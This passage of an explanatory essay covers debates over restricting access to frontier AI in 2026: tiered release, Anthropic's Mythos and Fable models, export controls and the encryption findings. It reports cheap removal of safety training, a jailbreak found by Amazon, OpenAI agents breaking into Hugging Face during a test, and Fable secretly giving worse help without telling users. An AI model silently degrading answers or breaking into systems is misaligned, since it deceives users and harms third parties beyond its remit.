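A company that hosts a model can monitor requests, close accounts, limit how many requests each account may send, and update the safeguards for all customers at once. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Chai Toh and Vasu Raj Jain argue that a developer loses all these controls over a downloaded copy.

Removing the safeguards from a downloaded model can also be cheap. In one case Toh and Jain cite, researchers undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 in computing costs. Other researchers have removed safeguards from a closed model through its fine-tuning service, but the provider can detect the attempt and end the customer's access. Testing an open-weight model before release therefore shows little about how modified versions will behave, and nobody has to test those versions before using them.

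Controls on hosted models are far from perfect. The scientists whom Anthropic banned had already got around its regional blocks, and the company could not tell whether their work was dangerous or legitimate. Banning a vaccine researcher by mistake does real harm. But a company that hosts its model can at least act on a suspicion and reverse the decision later.

Bengio and colleagues report that, for open-weight models, leaving harmful material out of the training data can be ten times as effective against malicious fine-tuning as defences added after training. This is a good answer to the irreversibility problem, because an attacker has to supply the knowledge that the model never learned. But an attacker may be able to do so by giving the model the missing documents or training it further. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that even thousands of training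 steps may take only minutes and tens of dollars once the attacker has the data. For hacking, it's also unclear whether developers can remove the knowledge that attackers need without removing what defenders need.

### Tiered release

Three recent proposals would match access to risk instead of opening or closing all models.

Toh and Jain propose that regulators sort models into three tiers. The first tier, for learning, would contain models whose abilities developers deliberately limit, and anyone could use or download them anonymously. The second, for exploration, would give researchers and businesses stronger models, with registration and monitoring requirements that increase as the models become more capable. The third would contain frontier models, which only vetted organizations could use and whose weights nobody could publicly release.

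Regulators would assign each model to a tier based on its capability, autonomy, field, intended use and safety record. If these factors pointed to different tiers, the highest would apply. For instance, a moderately capable agent that can acquire computing power and start other agents could be placed in the frontier tier because of its autonomy. Developers would have to show that a model had passed tests for dangerous capabilities and that its safeguards could withstand hostile fine-tuning.

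But such evidence mainly loosens the conditions within a tier. A frontier model that passed every test would still not become downloadable unless regulators changed the tier boundaries. Toh and Jain admit that restricting frontier models concentrates capability in fewer hands. To limit this, they rely on broad access to the exploration tier and structured access for outside researchers.

Özcan and colleagues propose tying openness more directly to evidence of safety. Most models could remain open. For riskier models that are useful to science, credentialed researchers could download the weights under rules like those for sensitive medical data. Others could experiment with the models in a sandbox, an isolated environment that doesn't give them the weights. Wider release would require credible evidence that people can manage the risks, under standards developed with AI safety institutes. They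 accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier.

Z.ai, which publishes open-weight models, helped write Tse and colleagues' framework, which sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. Developers may publish a green model's weights if the remaining risk is acceptable for both the original and any modified version. They should release yellow models in stages, limit them to vetted users or host them, and suspend the release of red ones. To decide which zone a model belongs in, developers should fine-tune it for harmful tasks and see how dangerous it becomes, since attackers could do the same. The framework sets lower danger thresholds for open-weight models than for closed ones, because a company that hosts its model can control some of the risk after release.

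| Proposal | Open to anyone | Restricted | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toh and Jain | Models for learning and some for exploration | Stronger research models and frontier models | Models above a fixed capability limit |
| Özcan and colleagues | Most models | Risky models with clear scientific benefits | Possibly some future models |
| Tse and colleagues | Green zone | Yellow zone | Red zone |

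Few developers of open-weight models report testing for tampering or releasing their models in stages. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* examined the documentation of ten widely downloaded language models from 2025. Only the documentation for OpenAI's gpt-oss reported tests of what happens when someone tampers with the model, and none of the ten mentioned staged release.

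### Giving defenders a head start

A developer can also restrict a model temporarily, so that people who repair software or prepare for outbreaks can use it before attackers do. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) calls the broader idea of favouring defenders "differential access". Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is a prominent example.

Defenders can use a restricted model to find software flaws, repair them and distribute the repairs before the developer makes the model more widely available. If this works, a short restriction has a lasting benefit rather than only postponing the danger, because attackers can't exploit a repaired flaw, whichever model they use.

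Z.ai gave selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 in controlled environments and delayed publishing the weights for two weeks. By contrast, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, OpenAI and Anthropic require organizations to register to use their models with the strongest hacking abilities, with no end date. Z.ai said that its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them of high or critical severity. Two weeks may be long enough for a security firm to test a model, but a small hospital could easily take longer to install a single update. The delay ought to last until enough people have installed the fixes.

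Which defenders get access also matters. *Asymmetry by Design* warns that denying access to all of them could create an "offensive overhang", in which attackers use AI that defenders lack. Hugging Face faced a similar problem when it investigated the July break-in by OpenAI's agents. Axios reports that safeguards on leading US models blocked its requests for help, so it used Z.ai's open GLM-5.2 instead. If only large security companies get early access, small organizations and volunteer software maintainers may face better-equipped attackers.

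A head start would have to be much longer in biology. Researchers could use a model to improve disease surveillance or develop antivirals that work against many viruses, but people would still need to test and manufacture the results. Restricting a dangerous biological capability for two weeks would therefore achieve almost nothing. The restriction might help if it lasted several years, but it would then no longer be a brief exception.

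### Guarding the physical steps

Making a biological weapon requires materials as well as information. Companies that make synthetic DNA can check orders for dangerous sequences and refuse suspicious ones. Bengio and colleagues think synthetic DNA is probably the most straightforward way to create a modified pathogen, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists worldwide screening of orders as a research priority.

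This has big advantages over restricting models. It works whether the attacker used a closed model, an open one or a textbook, and it doesn't prevent anyone from using AI for other purposes. It also gives the authorities time to intervene, since an order has to arrive before anyone can use it.

But screening has to cover nearly every supplier, or attackers can order from one that doesn't check. Gounder sees gaps in both DNA screening and US rules for risky research. Screening could also miss someone who already has legitimate access to dangerous material, and a model might still help that person.

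Screening and model safeguards work well together. In the simple model with a million users and *p* at one in a million, screening that stopped nine out of ten attempts would reduce the yearly risk from 63% to about 10%. If model safeguards stopped nine out of ten of the remaining attempts, the risk would fall to about 1%. The real benefit would probably be smaller, because someone clever enough to get past one barrier is more likely to get past the other. Still, good screening would allow wider access to models at the same level of risk.

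A hacker may need only a computer and an internet connection, and the attack can be over before anyone notices. Defenders can repair software and keep backups, but there is no obvious material, like DNA, whose sale they could control. The case for temporarily restricting a model is therefore stronger when its dangerous ability is hacking.

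## What happened when access was restricted in 2026?

Much of the year's argument over access began with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in early April but did not release to the public. The model had already found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic expected similar abilities to spread soon, possibly to people who would not use them safely, so it gave defenders a head start through a programme called Project Glasswing.

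### Project Glasswing

Anthropic named eleven other organizations as launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google and Microsoft; the chip and network firms Broadcom, Cisco and Nvidia; the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. According to *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing for cyber defence* (Tarre, 2026), they could scan their own systems and open-source software, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits.

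Most of the launch partners are very large companies, but a repair to Windows, for instance, also protects people who never touch the model.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by early June. That is an average of about 200 per partner. The total includes flaws whether or not they have been repaired, and a careless employee at a partner could leak a flaw before it is repaired.

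Anthropic then added about 150 organizations, bringing the total to roughly 200 in more than 15 countries, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners*. Anthropic did not list the new members, so people can't tell whether the company that runs their electricity grid has access unless the company says so. SecurityWeek found several that had announced themselves, including BT, Hitachi and the security firm Dragos.

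Anthropic had said from the start that wider release would depend on whether it could build good enough safeguards. In June, two months later, it decided that its safeguards were good enough for a wider release, but it still withheld the hacking abilities. An Anthropic manager told Axios that the company planned to let more security organizations apply for access to them, but had no clear timeline (*Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026).

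### The terms of Claude Fable 5

On June 9 Anthropic released one new model under two names. Glasswing partners got Claude Mythos 5, without the safeguards against hacking. Everyone else could buy Claude Fable 5, which has the same weights and more safeguards.

The safeguards are classifiers that monitor each conversation. When one flags a request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead. Anthropic said at launch that users would be notified whenever this happened, and that it happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The classifiers covered hacking, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing one.

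Anthropic used to block only a narrow set of requests about biological weapons, but Fable passed most questions about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8. One reason was a test in which Mythos 5 predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's shell. The virus was a harmless one that doctors use to deliver gene therapies. Mythos 5 did better than specialized software, although Anthropic had not trained it for the task. Someone could use the same skill to design a dangerous virus.

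Anthropic's safety document, *System Card* (2026), concludes that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The company judged that the model did not reach the threshold for helping to make novel weapons, but was less sure of this than with earlier models. In a later post on improving the safeguards, Anthropic wrote that it had known they would frustrate legitimate biologists, and had accepted this because misuse could be catastrophic. It planned to give a small number of researchers a version without the biology limits.

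For hacking, there is better evidence that the safeguards worked. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a trick that would unlock a wide range of forbidden behaviour, and did not find one. The UK's AI Security Institute made some progress toward one in a short test. Anthropic thinks it probably can't rule such tricks out, and aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it can catch people using them.

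### The limit that users could not see

The system card also described a limit on Fable's help with building frontier AI. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted the original wording on his blog the day after the release. If a customer asked for help with work such as designing an AI chip or the equipment for training a large model, Fable would give less effective help without telling the customer or switching to Opus 4.8. Anthropic could do this by, for example, altering the customer's prompt or adjusting the model's internal calculations. The company expected the limit to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

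Anthropic restricted access because it feared that Fable would speed up other AI developers, who might build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards, though it said it was uncertain how severe this risk was. The decision had little to do with terrorists or criminals.

Many researchers were angry. Willison disliked the idea of a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to slow down research that might conflict with Anthropic's own goals. Hidden interference can also do damage that an open refusal can't. If a university team asks Fable to help test a cheaper way of training models, and Fable's interference makes the test fail, the team might abandon a good method without learning why it failed.

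Anthropic changed course on June 10, one day after the release. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying, "We made the wrong tradeoff." The spokesperson said flagged requests would now visibly go to Opus 4.8, and API customers would get a reason.

Anthropic still limits help with building frontier AI, but it no longer keeps those limits secret. It gave Quiroz-Gutierrez a further reason for them, which is that foreign adversaries might use Claude to improve their chips.

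Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, proposed the opposite rule, under which everyone except the laboratory with the best model could use it to develop frontier AI. He thought this would stop the frontier from advancing, though a rival could still use the best model to build a better one. His rule would, however, keep the leader from using its own model to pull further ahead. Anthropic's rule lets its staff use Mythos 5 in their research but denies outsiders the same help. This restriction concentrates power more than any other limit on Fable, because AI research is the ability that most helps a leader extend its lead.

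### A voluntary order and a compulsory one

On June 2, a week before the Fable release, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. According to Al Habtoor Research Centre, the order asks developers to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release, and states that it creates no licensing requirement. It also sets up a clearinghouse where AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can share information about software flaws. Both schemes are voluntary. Just Security, a website on law and national security, argued that the administration could not lawfully have imposed licensing unless an existing or new statute authorized it.

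Ten days later, on June 12, the Commerce Department took a different legal route and applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Under these controls, companies need a licence to send certain technology abroad, and sharing it with a foreigner inside the United States can also count as an export. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality in real time, so it shut out all customers. Fable had been on sale for three days. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known US use of export controls of this kind.

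American customers lost access to the models along with all other customers, although the order did not bar Americans from using them. Anthropic's American employees were still allowed to use the models, so an order aimed at foreigners may have restricted publicly available models to use inside the company.

The department's letter cited national security but gave no specifics. According to the risk analysis firm RANE (2026), the order reportedly followed Amazon's report of a jailbreak, which made the White House worry about China's access to Mythos 5. The administration was also in a long dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. A critic quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspected that the order had more to do with that dispute than with the model.

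### What Amazon had found

At the end of June, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gave the company's account of the jailbreak. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to phrase requests so that Fable would look for software flaws when its safeguards should have stopped it. Fable found several, and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Many weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Every model it tested, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If these results are right, the jailbreak added almost no risk, because attackers could already get nearly the same help elsewhere. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion, but Amazon and the government could easily have exposed a false claim by repeating the test, since customers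 can use most of those models.

To leave a margin for error, Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless and allow only those that look clearly safe. Someone can therefore get past the safeguards and gain little. A minor jailbreak might only get the model to explain a routine bug that the classifiers would have blocked as a precaution, while a serious one gets it to help with a real attack. Anthropic says that the Amazon technique was minor and involved only routine defensive work.

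Anthropic had objected to the order on the day it arrived. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in law that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts. It also argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to withdraw a model, no developer could release anything new. That argument is strong if, as Anthropic suspects, no developer can yet make a model immune to jailbreaks, because requiring perfect safeguards would then in effect ban new frontier models.

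### How the models came back

The government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26. Four days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required" for either Mythos 5 or Fable 5, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The controls had lasted 18 days. Fable 5 became available worldwide again on July 1.

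By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocked harmless requests more often when people were writing and debugging ordinary software. US government testers examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong.

Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, assign staff to help with testing, provide computing power, and share its reports on misuse before publishing them. Some of these promises extended work it was already doing. According to Bove (2026), Lutnick said the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests. He was using the word in a political sense, which covers much more than a repair to one classifier. Outsiders can't easily tell whether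 the new classifier or the promises ended the controls.

The known safety benefit was small, because the new classifier blocks something that weaker models could already do. Among other harms, an order meant to protect national security took Mythos 5, the best available tool, from Glasswing partners, who were repairing important software. They lost it for two weeks or longer, though they could still use Anthropic's other models.

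### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

On June 26, the day some US organizations got Mythos 5 back, OpenAI confirmed that it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organizations vetted by the federal government. RANE (2026) reported that OpenAI limited the release under pressure from the administration. OpenAI said that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", but that cooperating was the best way to reach a wider release.

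The restriction lasted a few weeks. GPT-5.6 Sol was on public sale when OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack later that summer. Such a short delay helps only if testers or defenders use it, and a list of approved customers doesn't ensure that they will.

No export order forced OpenAI to do this. But Anthropic's models had disappeared from the market two weeks earlier, so OpenAI had good reason to think refusing would harm it. *What Should Be Done* (2026), an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, a US technology think tank, argued the same day that the voluntary order had really created an involuntary preapproval system, citing Fable and GPT-5.6 as evidence. Two cases in one month are weak evidence of a system, and the administration might have been improvising. Axios' *AI+ Government* described the administration's policy in June as case-by-case intervention without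 clear rules.

The case for calling it a licensing system later grew stronger. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August and declined to publish it. In December, VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the National Security Agency (NSA) examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compared this to a secret regulatory regime. He doesn't name the models, so readers can't judge whether the decisions were sensible. But if the government can stop a release, companies have to treat its approval as a requirement, whatever the order calls it.

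OpenAI's next major restriction followed rules the company had published itself. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that the company confirmed in September that Astra had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI planned to release Astra broadly but limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first, so most customers would get the model without those abilities, as with Fable.

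### The encryption findings

Encryption protects bank transfers and private messages by scrambling data so that only someone with the right key can read it. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) openly described new attacks on two encryption methods that its researchers found with Mythos Preview. Neither attack affected any system in use. One targeted a proposed method for digital signatures, and the other targeted a deliberately weakened version of a common cipher.

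Later discoveries were more sensitive. While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in encryption that protects the internet today. They told the US government and this time kept the details secret.

On December 2 the NSA, which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, publicly urged a faster move to newer encryption. It said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some systems in use, according to PBS News' *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026). The next day The New York Times reported that, weeks earlier, the agency had privately asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency (summarized in Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*).

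VandeHei adds that Google had also reported fast progress, though to a lesser extent. The companies had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Some intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. VandeHei could not establish whether every company had agreed to pause.

The NSA has neither confirmed nor clearly denied the request. On December 8 it said that it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). But it would not say whether it had asked for a pause (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*). The agency could have asked for one and still be right that it was not slowing AI, since a pause in one field of mathematics would hardly slow AI as a whole.

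In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, and that they were not publishing their methods. They were also adding safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used encryption. The companies did not mention a pause. They defended the research itself, arguing that finding a weakness early gives defenders time to act and that other countries could make the same discoveries.

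The new safeguards cover the companies' internal models as well as the ones they sell. In this respect they are fairer than Fable's limit on building AI, which applies only to outsiders. The restriction also has a natural end, because the secret will be much less useful once nearly everyone has switched to post-quantum encryption, which uses different mathematics and is designed to withstand quantum computers. People can protect themselves this way without knowing the details. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to switch their own systems in the first half of 2027.

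Until then, a few people at the companies and in the US government know where the older encryption is weak. One of the agencies involved, the NSA, is also among the world's best at breaking codes. It could use the findings to read messages that foreign governments, companies or journalists believe are secure, and nobody outside would know. The NSA has warned people to upgrade, and it would lose this advantage as they did, but upgrading takes years for many organizations.

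Secrecy also made the danger hard to judge. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that even security experts struggled to tell how serious it was. Earlier that week Anthropic had published a different discovery, a theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption, which independent cryptographers examined and found impractical. They could not examine the secret findings. Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies fell sharply, and a US official said that "people don't need to hoard food".

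### Dangers, criteria and appeals

| Restriction | Decided by | Stated danger | Published criteria | What excluded people could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Anthropic | Cyberattacks | Release once safeguards reliably prevent misuse | Wait for Anthropic to admit them |
| Fable 5: hacking and biology | Anthropic | Cyberattacks, dangerous biology | Blocked subjects and test results | Seek special access as Anthropic expands it |
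| Fable 5: building frontier AI | Anthropic | Rivals with weaker safeguards | Blocked subjects | Complain publicly |
| Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Commerce Department | National security, without details | None in the letter | Anthropic could negotiate, but its customers could not |
| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, under government pressure | None specified in its announcement | None at the time, and the later framework is secret | Wait |
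| Encryption findings | Anthropic and OpenAI, working with the government | Attacks on widely used encryption | None for who may see them | Upgrade their encryption |

The companies were more specific about the danger than the government was, which made their decisions easier to criticize. A biologist can read Anthropic's test results and argue that they do not justify blocking most of her questions, but the June 12 letter contained no evidence to dispute.

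It is still much harder to agree on how much of a danger is too much than to name the danger. Anthropic promised to release Mythos-level abilities once its safeguards could "reliably prevent misuse", but Anthropic itself would decide what counted as reliable. After the June episode, it began drafting a common standard for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. They would score each jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score very low on the first measure. If the government had already accepted such a standard, it would have had to explain its other concerns before withdrawing the models.

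None of these restrictions had a published procedure for independent appeal. The Commerce Department listened to Anthropic partly because the company could offer things in return, such as early access to its next models. A Brazilian software company that had built a product on Fable had no one to ask for help, and nothing to offer in return.

People also need to know about a restriction before they can challenge it. Researchers got Anthropic to change its hidden limit within a day, but only because the company had described the limit in the system card and someone had read that section. If the government has rejected models in secret, as VandeHei reports, the developers presumably know and can argue their case, but their customers, the courts and Congress may not know that a decision was made.

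## Is safety used as a pretext for limiting access?

When people learned that Fable 5 would quietly give worse help to anyone building frontier AI, many suspected that Anthropic was using safety as a cover for business. Similar accusations had been going around since the spring. They are often run together, but they rest on three different claims:

1. AI companies have invented the dangers.
2. The dangers are real, but companies exaggerate them for gain.
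3. The dangers are real, perhaps as bad as the companies say, and still do not justify giving a few companies control.

A critic can believe that every warning from an AI company is honest and still object to the company's power. Evidence that a model is dangerous therefore addresses only some critics' objections.

### Invented or exaggerated

Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, comes closest to calling the dangers invented. In a spring interview with Turing Post, he said that AI is a tool and "not Robocop", and recalled that people once described GPT-2 as too dangerous to release. "And now we laugh about it," he said. But he also worried about powerful models leaking, or reaching people with bad intentions while everyone else has no access. A few months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which makes it very hard to maintain that AI hacking is an invented danger.

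The charge of exaggeration is more common. Altman called Anthropic's marketing of Claude Mythos "fear-based" in April, according to Index.vn. Delangue used almost the same phrase, and said that a few days after Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, companies connected with the project began emailing Hugging Face to sell it commercial agreements. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that critics have long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", or advertising a product by saying how dangerous it is. Anthropic, worth $965 billion, had just filed confidentially to go public when it suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development. *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026) notes that both companies called for a global slowdown, released flagship models and filed to go public within a fortnight.

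This is weak evidence of exaggeration, though it looks bad. Anthropic wanted a slowdown only if its global peers agreed and someone could enforce it, and a company can sincerely want that while competing in the meantime. The emails to Hugging Face show that some firms tried to profit from fear of Mythos, which they could have done whether or not the fear was justified.

A better way to find exaggeration is to compare a company's claims about a model with what the model does. For Mythos Preview, the comparison mostly supports Anthropic's claims. Its partners found many serious software flaws with the model, and a Chinese developer's model soon matched leading US models on one hacking test, as Anthropic had said others would.

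Frightening marketing can also backfire. Altman compared Anthropic to a company that announces it has built a bomb and then sells bomb shelters. Andrew Ng, who founded the Google Brain research team, replied that a company that talks like this makes the government more likely to put export controls on the bomb. Ng didn't think Fable was anything like a bomb, and he opposed the controls. When the government imposed them, Anthropic had to argue that the flaw that prompted them was minor, and that month it had a strong financial interest in making its model sound less dangerous.

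### Jeremy Howard's argument

Jeremy Howard, the Fast.ai co-founder who later objected to Fable's limits, argued against concentrated control in July 2023. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) responded to a white paper that proposed safety standards for frontier models and discussed licensing their developers. Many of the people who wrote the white paper had connections to OpenAI or Google. Howard accepted that AI might become powerful enough to be a catastrophic threat, but argued that in that case the proposal could make things much worse.

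He reasons that an AI model is a general-purpose tool, like a computer or a pen, so nobody can guarantee that it will never cause harm. If the law requires such a guarantee, a developer can comply only by keeping the model to itself and offering the public a narrow service. People inside the company can still fine-tune the full model, study its weights and use it to build the next one, so their advantage grows.

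Everyone who wants money or power then has a strong reason to get the full model too. Some will train their own, some will steal one, and others will take jobs at the companies or government departments that decide who gets access. Because the licensing board would decide who may build the most powerful technology on Earth, it could itself become the most powerful group in the world. People who obey the rules and can't afford their own model would be left out.

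The more a model can do, the more its owner gains by being the only one who has it, so proof that AI is extremely dangerous does not refute this argument. Howard and the people he criticized could agree completely about the danger and still disagree about licensing.

Parts of the essay are out of date. Howard put the cost of training a leading model at about $100 million, which every company on a list of the world's 2,000 largest could have afforded. The full cost is now in the billions. This makes concentration of power a bigger problem than he described, but it also weakens his claim that controlling AI is futile, since fewer people can get around a restriction by training their own model. He also thought that control would require surveillance of ordinary computers, because gamers could pool their graphics chips to train a model. A rule that covered only the largest training runs could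 avoid that surveillance.

Howard wrote that developing a model "cannot be a harmful activity", because a model does harm only when somebody uses it. He wanted the law to regulate risky uses, such as those in medicine. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and OpenAI never intended to release the main model involved. Rules about use would have covered the attack only if they treated a developer's own tests as use.

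Howard also compared the fear of open AI with the old fear of giving everyone an education or a vote. He argued that most people are good and that, with full access to AI, they would help find and counter threats. But the usual case for restriction assumes only that a few people would do harm, and Howard's hope that everyone else could stop them is much more reasonable for software attacks than for an engineered virus.

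These objections apply less to his practical proposals. He suggested hardening dangerous equipment, such as machines that print DNA, and requiring people to disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure. Neither measure gives an AI company control over who may use its models.

### Altman at the G7

On June 17, 2026, five days after the export order took Fable off the market, Altman made a related argument to G7 leaders in Évian-les-Bains, France. "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine," he told them, according to excerpts released by OpenAI and reported in The Star's *OpenAI chief tells G7 to 'not cede responsibilities' to AI giants*. He said that technologists know a lot about AI but have no "special wisdom about humanity", and warned that real risks could be used to justify concentrating power.

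Altman's appeal to the leaders allowed for safeguards. Axios' *New global order* (2026) reports that he called for an international forum to set testing standards and provide impartial analysis of risks. He said that once guardrails were in place, "we must err toward human liberty". He published a similar proposal in early July. SiliconANGLE (2026) noted that enforcement remained an open question, because what happens in a datacenter is harder to inspect than an aircraft.

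Howard and Altman both fear that safety measures will leave a few people in charge, but they want different remedies. Howard wanted people to have the models themselves. He cited OpenAI's own interface to GPT-4 as a service that gives people only "a small window" into a model. Altman wants everyone to be able to use AI under rules that democracies make, and OpenAI could meet that goal without publishing any model weights.

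Capacity's *Tech titans caution G7* (2026) reports that Amodei and Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, joined him in warning that companies should not govern the technology alone.

### Liberty and safety

In August, Altman told the podcaster David Senra that he worried about AI escaping human control and about how people react to that fear. Some are so nervous, he said, that they "feel a need to protect the world" and conclude that "we should trade off a lot of liberty for safety". Wheatley (2026), in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*, took this as a thinly veiled reference to Amodei. This accusation differs from that of fear-based marketing because Altman was describing frightened people who mean well. If he is right about them, their sincerity would not make their plans any safer.

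Altman went further in an October interview with Politico (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*). He said he would not give up the benefits of AI, or people's freedom to use it, for a promise of no hacks, scams or misuse. But he would not accept the gravest dangers, such as people losing control of AI. He said he understood why some people want one laboratory to hold AI and share the gains, but called this "a completely unacceptable trade-off". An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the rules the company proposes apply only to frontier models.

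*OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI benefits justify accepting some risks* (Revell, 2026) presented the interview as opposition to Anthropic's call for slower development. But Altman had joined that call three weeks earlier, as *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (Huo, 2026) reported. His support for the call is compatible with the interview, because a company can favour building stronger models more slowly and still want everyone to be able to use the ones it has built.

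Accepting some harm is a sensible principle. Societies accept some fraud in order to have banks, and some deaths in order to have cars. But the principle is easier to apply to hacks and scams than to a terrorist using AI to start an epidemic, and it gives a developer no way to decide how large a chance of an epidemic to accept. An epidemic could also kill people who have never used the model, so the decision affects more than the liberty of its users.

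### The critics of 2026

Andy Konwinski, who co-founded the software company Databricks and the AI search company Perplexity, agrees with Anthropic that advanced AI could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, he says he understands the instinct to centralize access. He thinks many leaders of the frontier laboratories are thoughtful, but writes that good intentions "are not a governance system". He objects to the hidden limit on Fable because Anthropic "assumed the decision was theirs to make".

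Konwinski supports openness within limits. He proposes a research commons that would give scientists from many institutions large amounts of computing power and access to the best models without their having to join a frontier laboratory. Governments, philanthropists and companies would fund it. He admits that its budget could not match those of the biggest laboratories, but hopes that having less money would push its researchers toward ideas the laboratories overlook.

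Konwinski supports this with the history of the internet, which began as a research network. Telecom and computing companies had strong reasons to want a closed system, but engineers such as Vint Cerf and Tim Berners-Lee designed protocols that anyone could build on. This shows that openness can depend on a few early decisions. The example is less useful for judging danger, because a protocol for linking computers doesn't help anyone design a pathogen. Konwinski also cites medicine and aviation, where people made progress by openly finding one another's mistakes. These are better examples of open scrutiny than of open access, because both fields rely heavily on licences. Any scientist may criticize a new drug, but a company can't sell it without approval.

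*The fight to keep AI research in the open* (Heath, 2026) reports that Konwinski is spending $100 million of his own money on this cause through the Laude Institute, which he co-founded. That suggests he is sincere, but he may also benefit, since companies like the ones he founded do better when they can choose among many good models. His institute organized a meeting of researchers and executives in San Francisco at the end of June, where Heath found overwhelming concern about the power of the frontier laboratories. A meeting called to discuss that problem was bound to attract people who worry about it, so their concern is weak evidence of what AI researchers in general think.

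Ng sorts Fable's limits by purpose. He considers the limits on hacking and biological weapons well justified, but he sees the limit on building AI differently because it hinders possible competitors and because Anthropic has benefited enormously from open research. His former team at Google freely published the design on which modern language models depend. He asks readers to imagine that Microsoft barred people from using its tools to write competing software. Ng has an interest in the matter, since he teaches AI developers and invests in AI start-ups, and both groups suffer when a supplier suddenly changes its terms. His distinction is still a good one, and people who don't share that interest can use it too.

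Delangue thinks it is "totally fine" for a company to keep its models closed for business reasons. His main complaint is about companies that do so but say it is for safety. He also believes that restricting access makes people less safe, because a few organizations end up with powerful tools that most defenders lack. As evidence, he says that people repair open-source software much faster than closed software. This applies less well to open-weight models, since nobody can force a repair onto copies that people have already downloaded. Hugging Face, which Delangue runs, also depends on open models for its business. *Hugging Face's CEO on Open Source AI* (Delangue, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026) puts its recurring revenue at more than $100 million a year.

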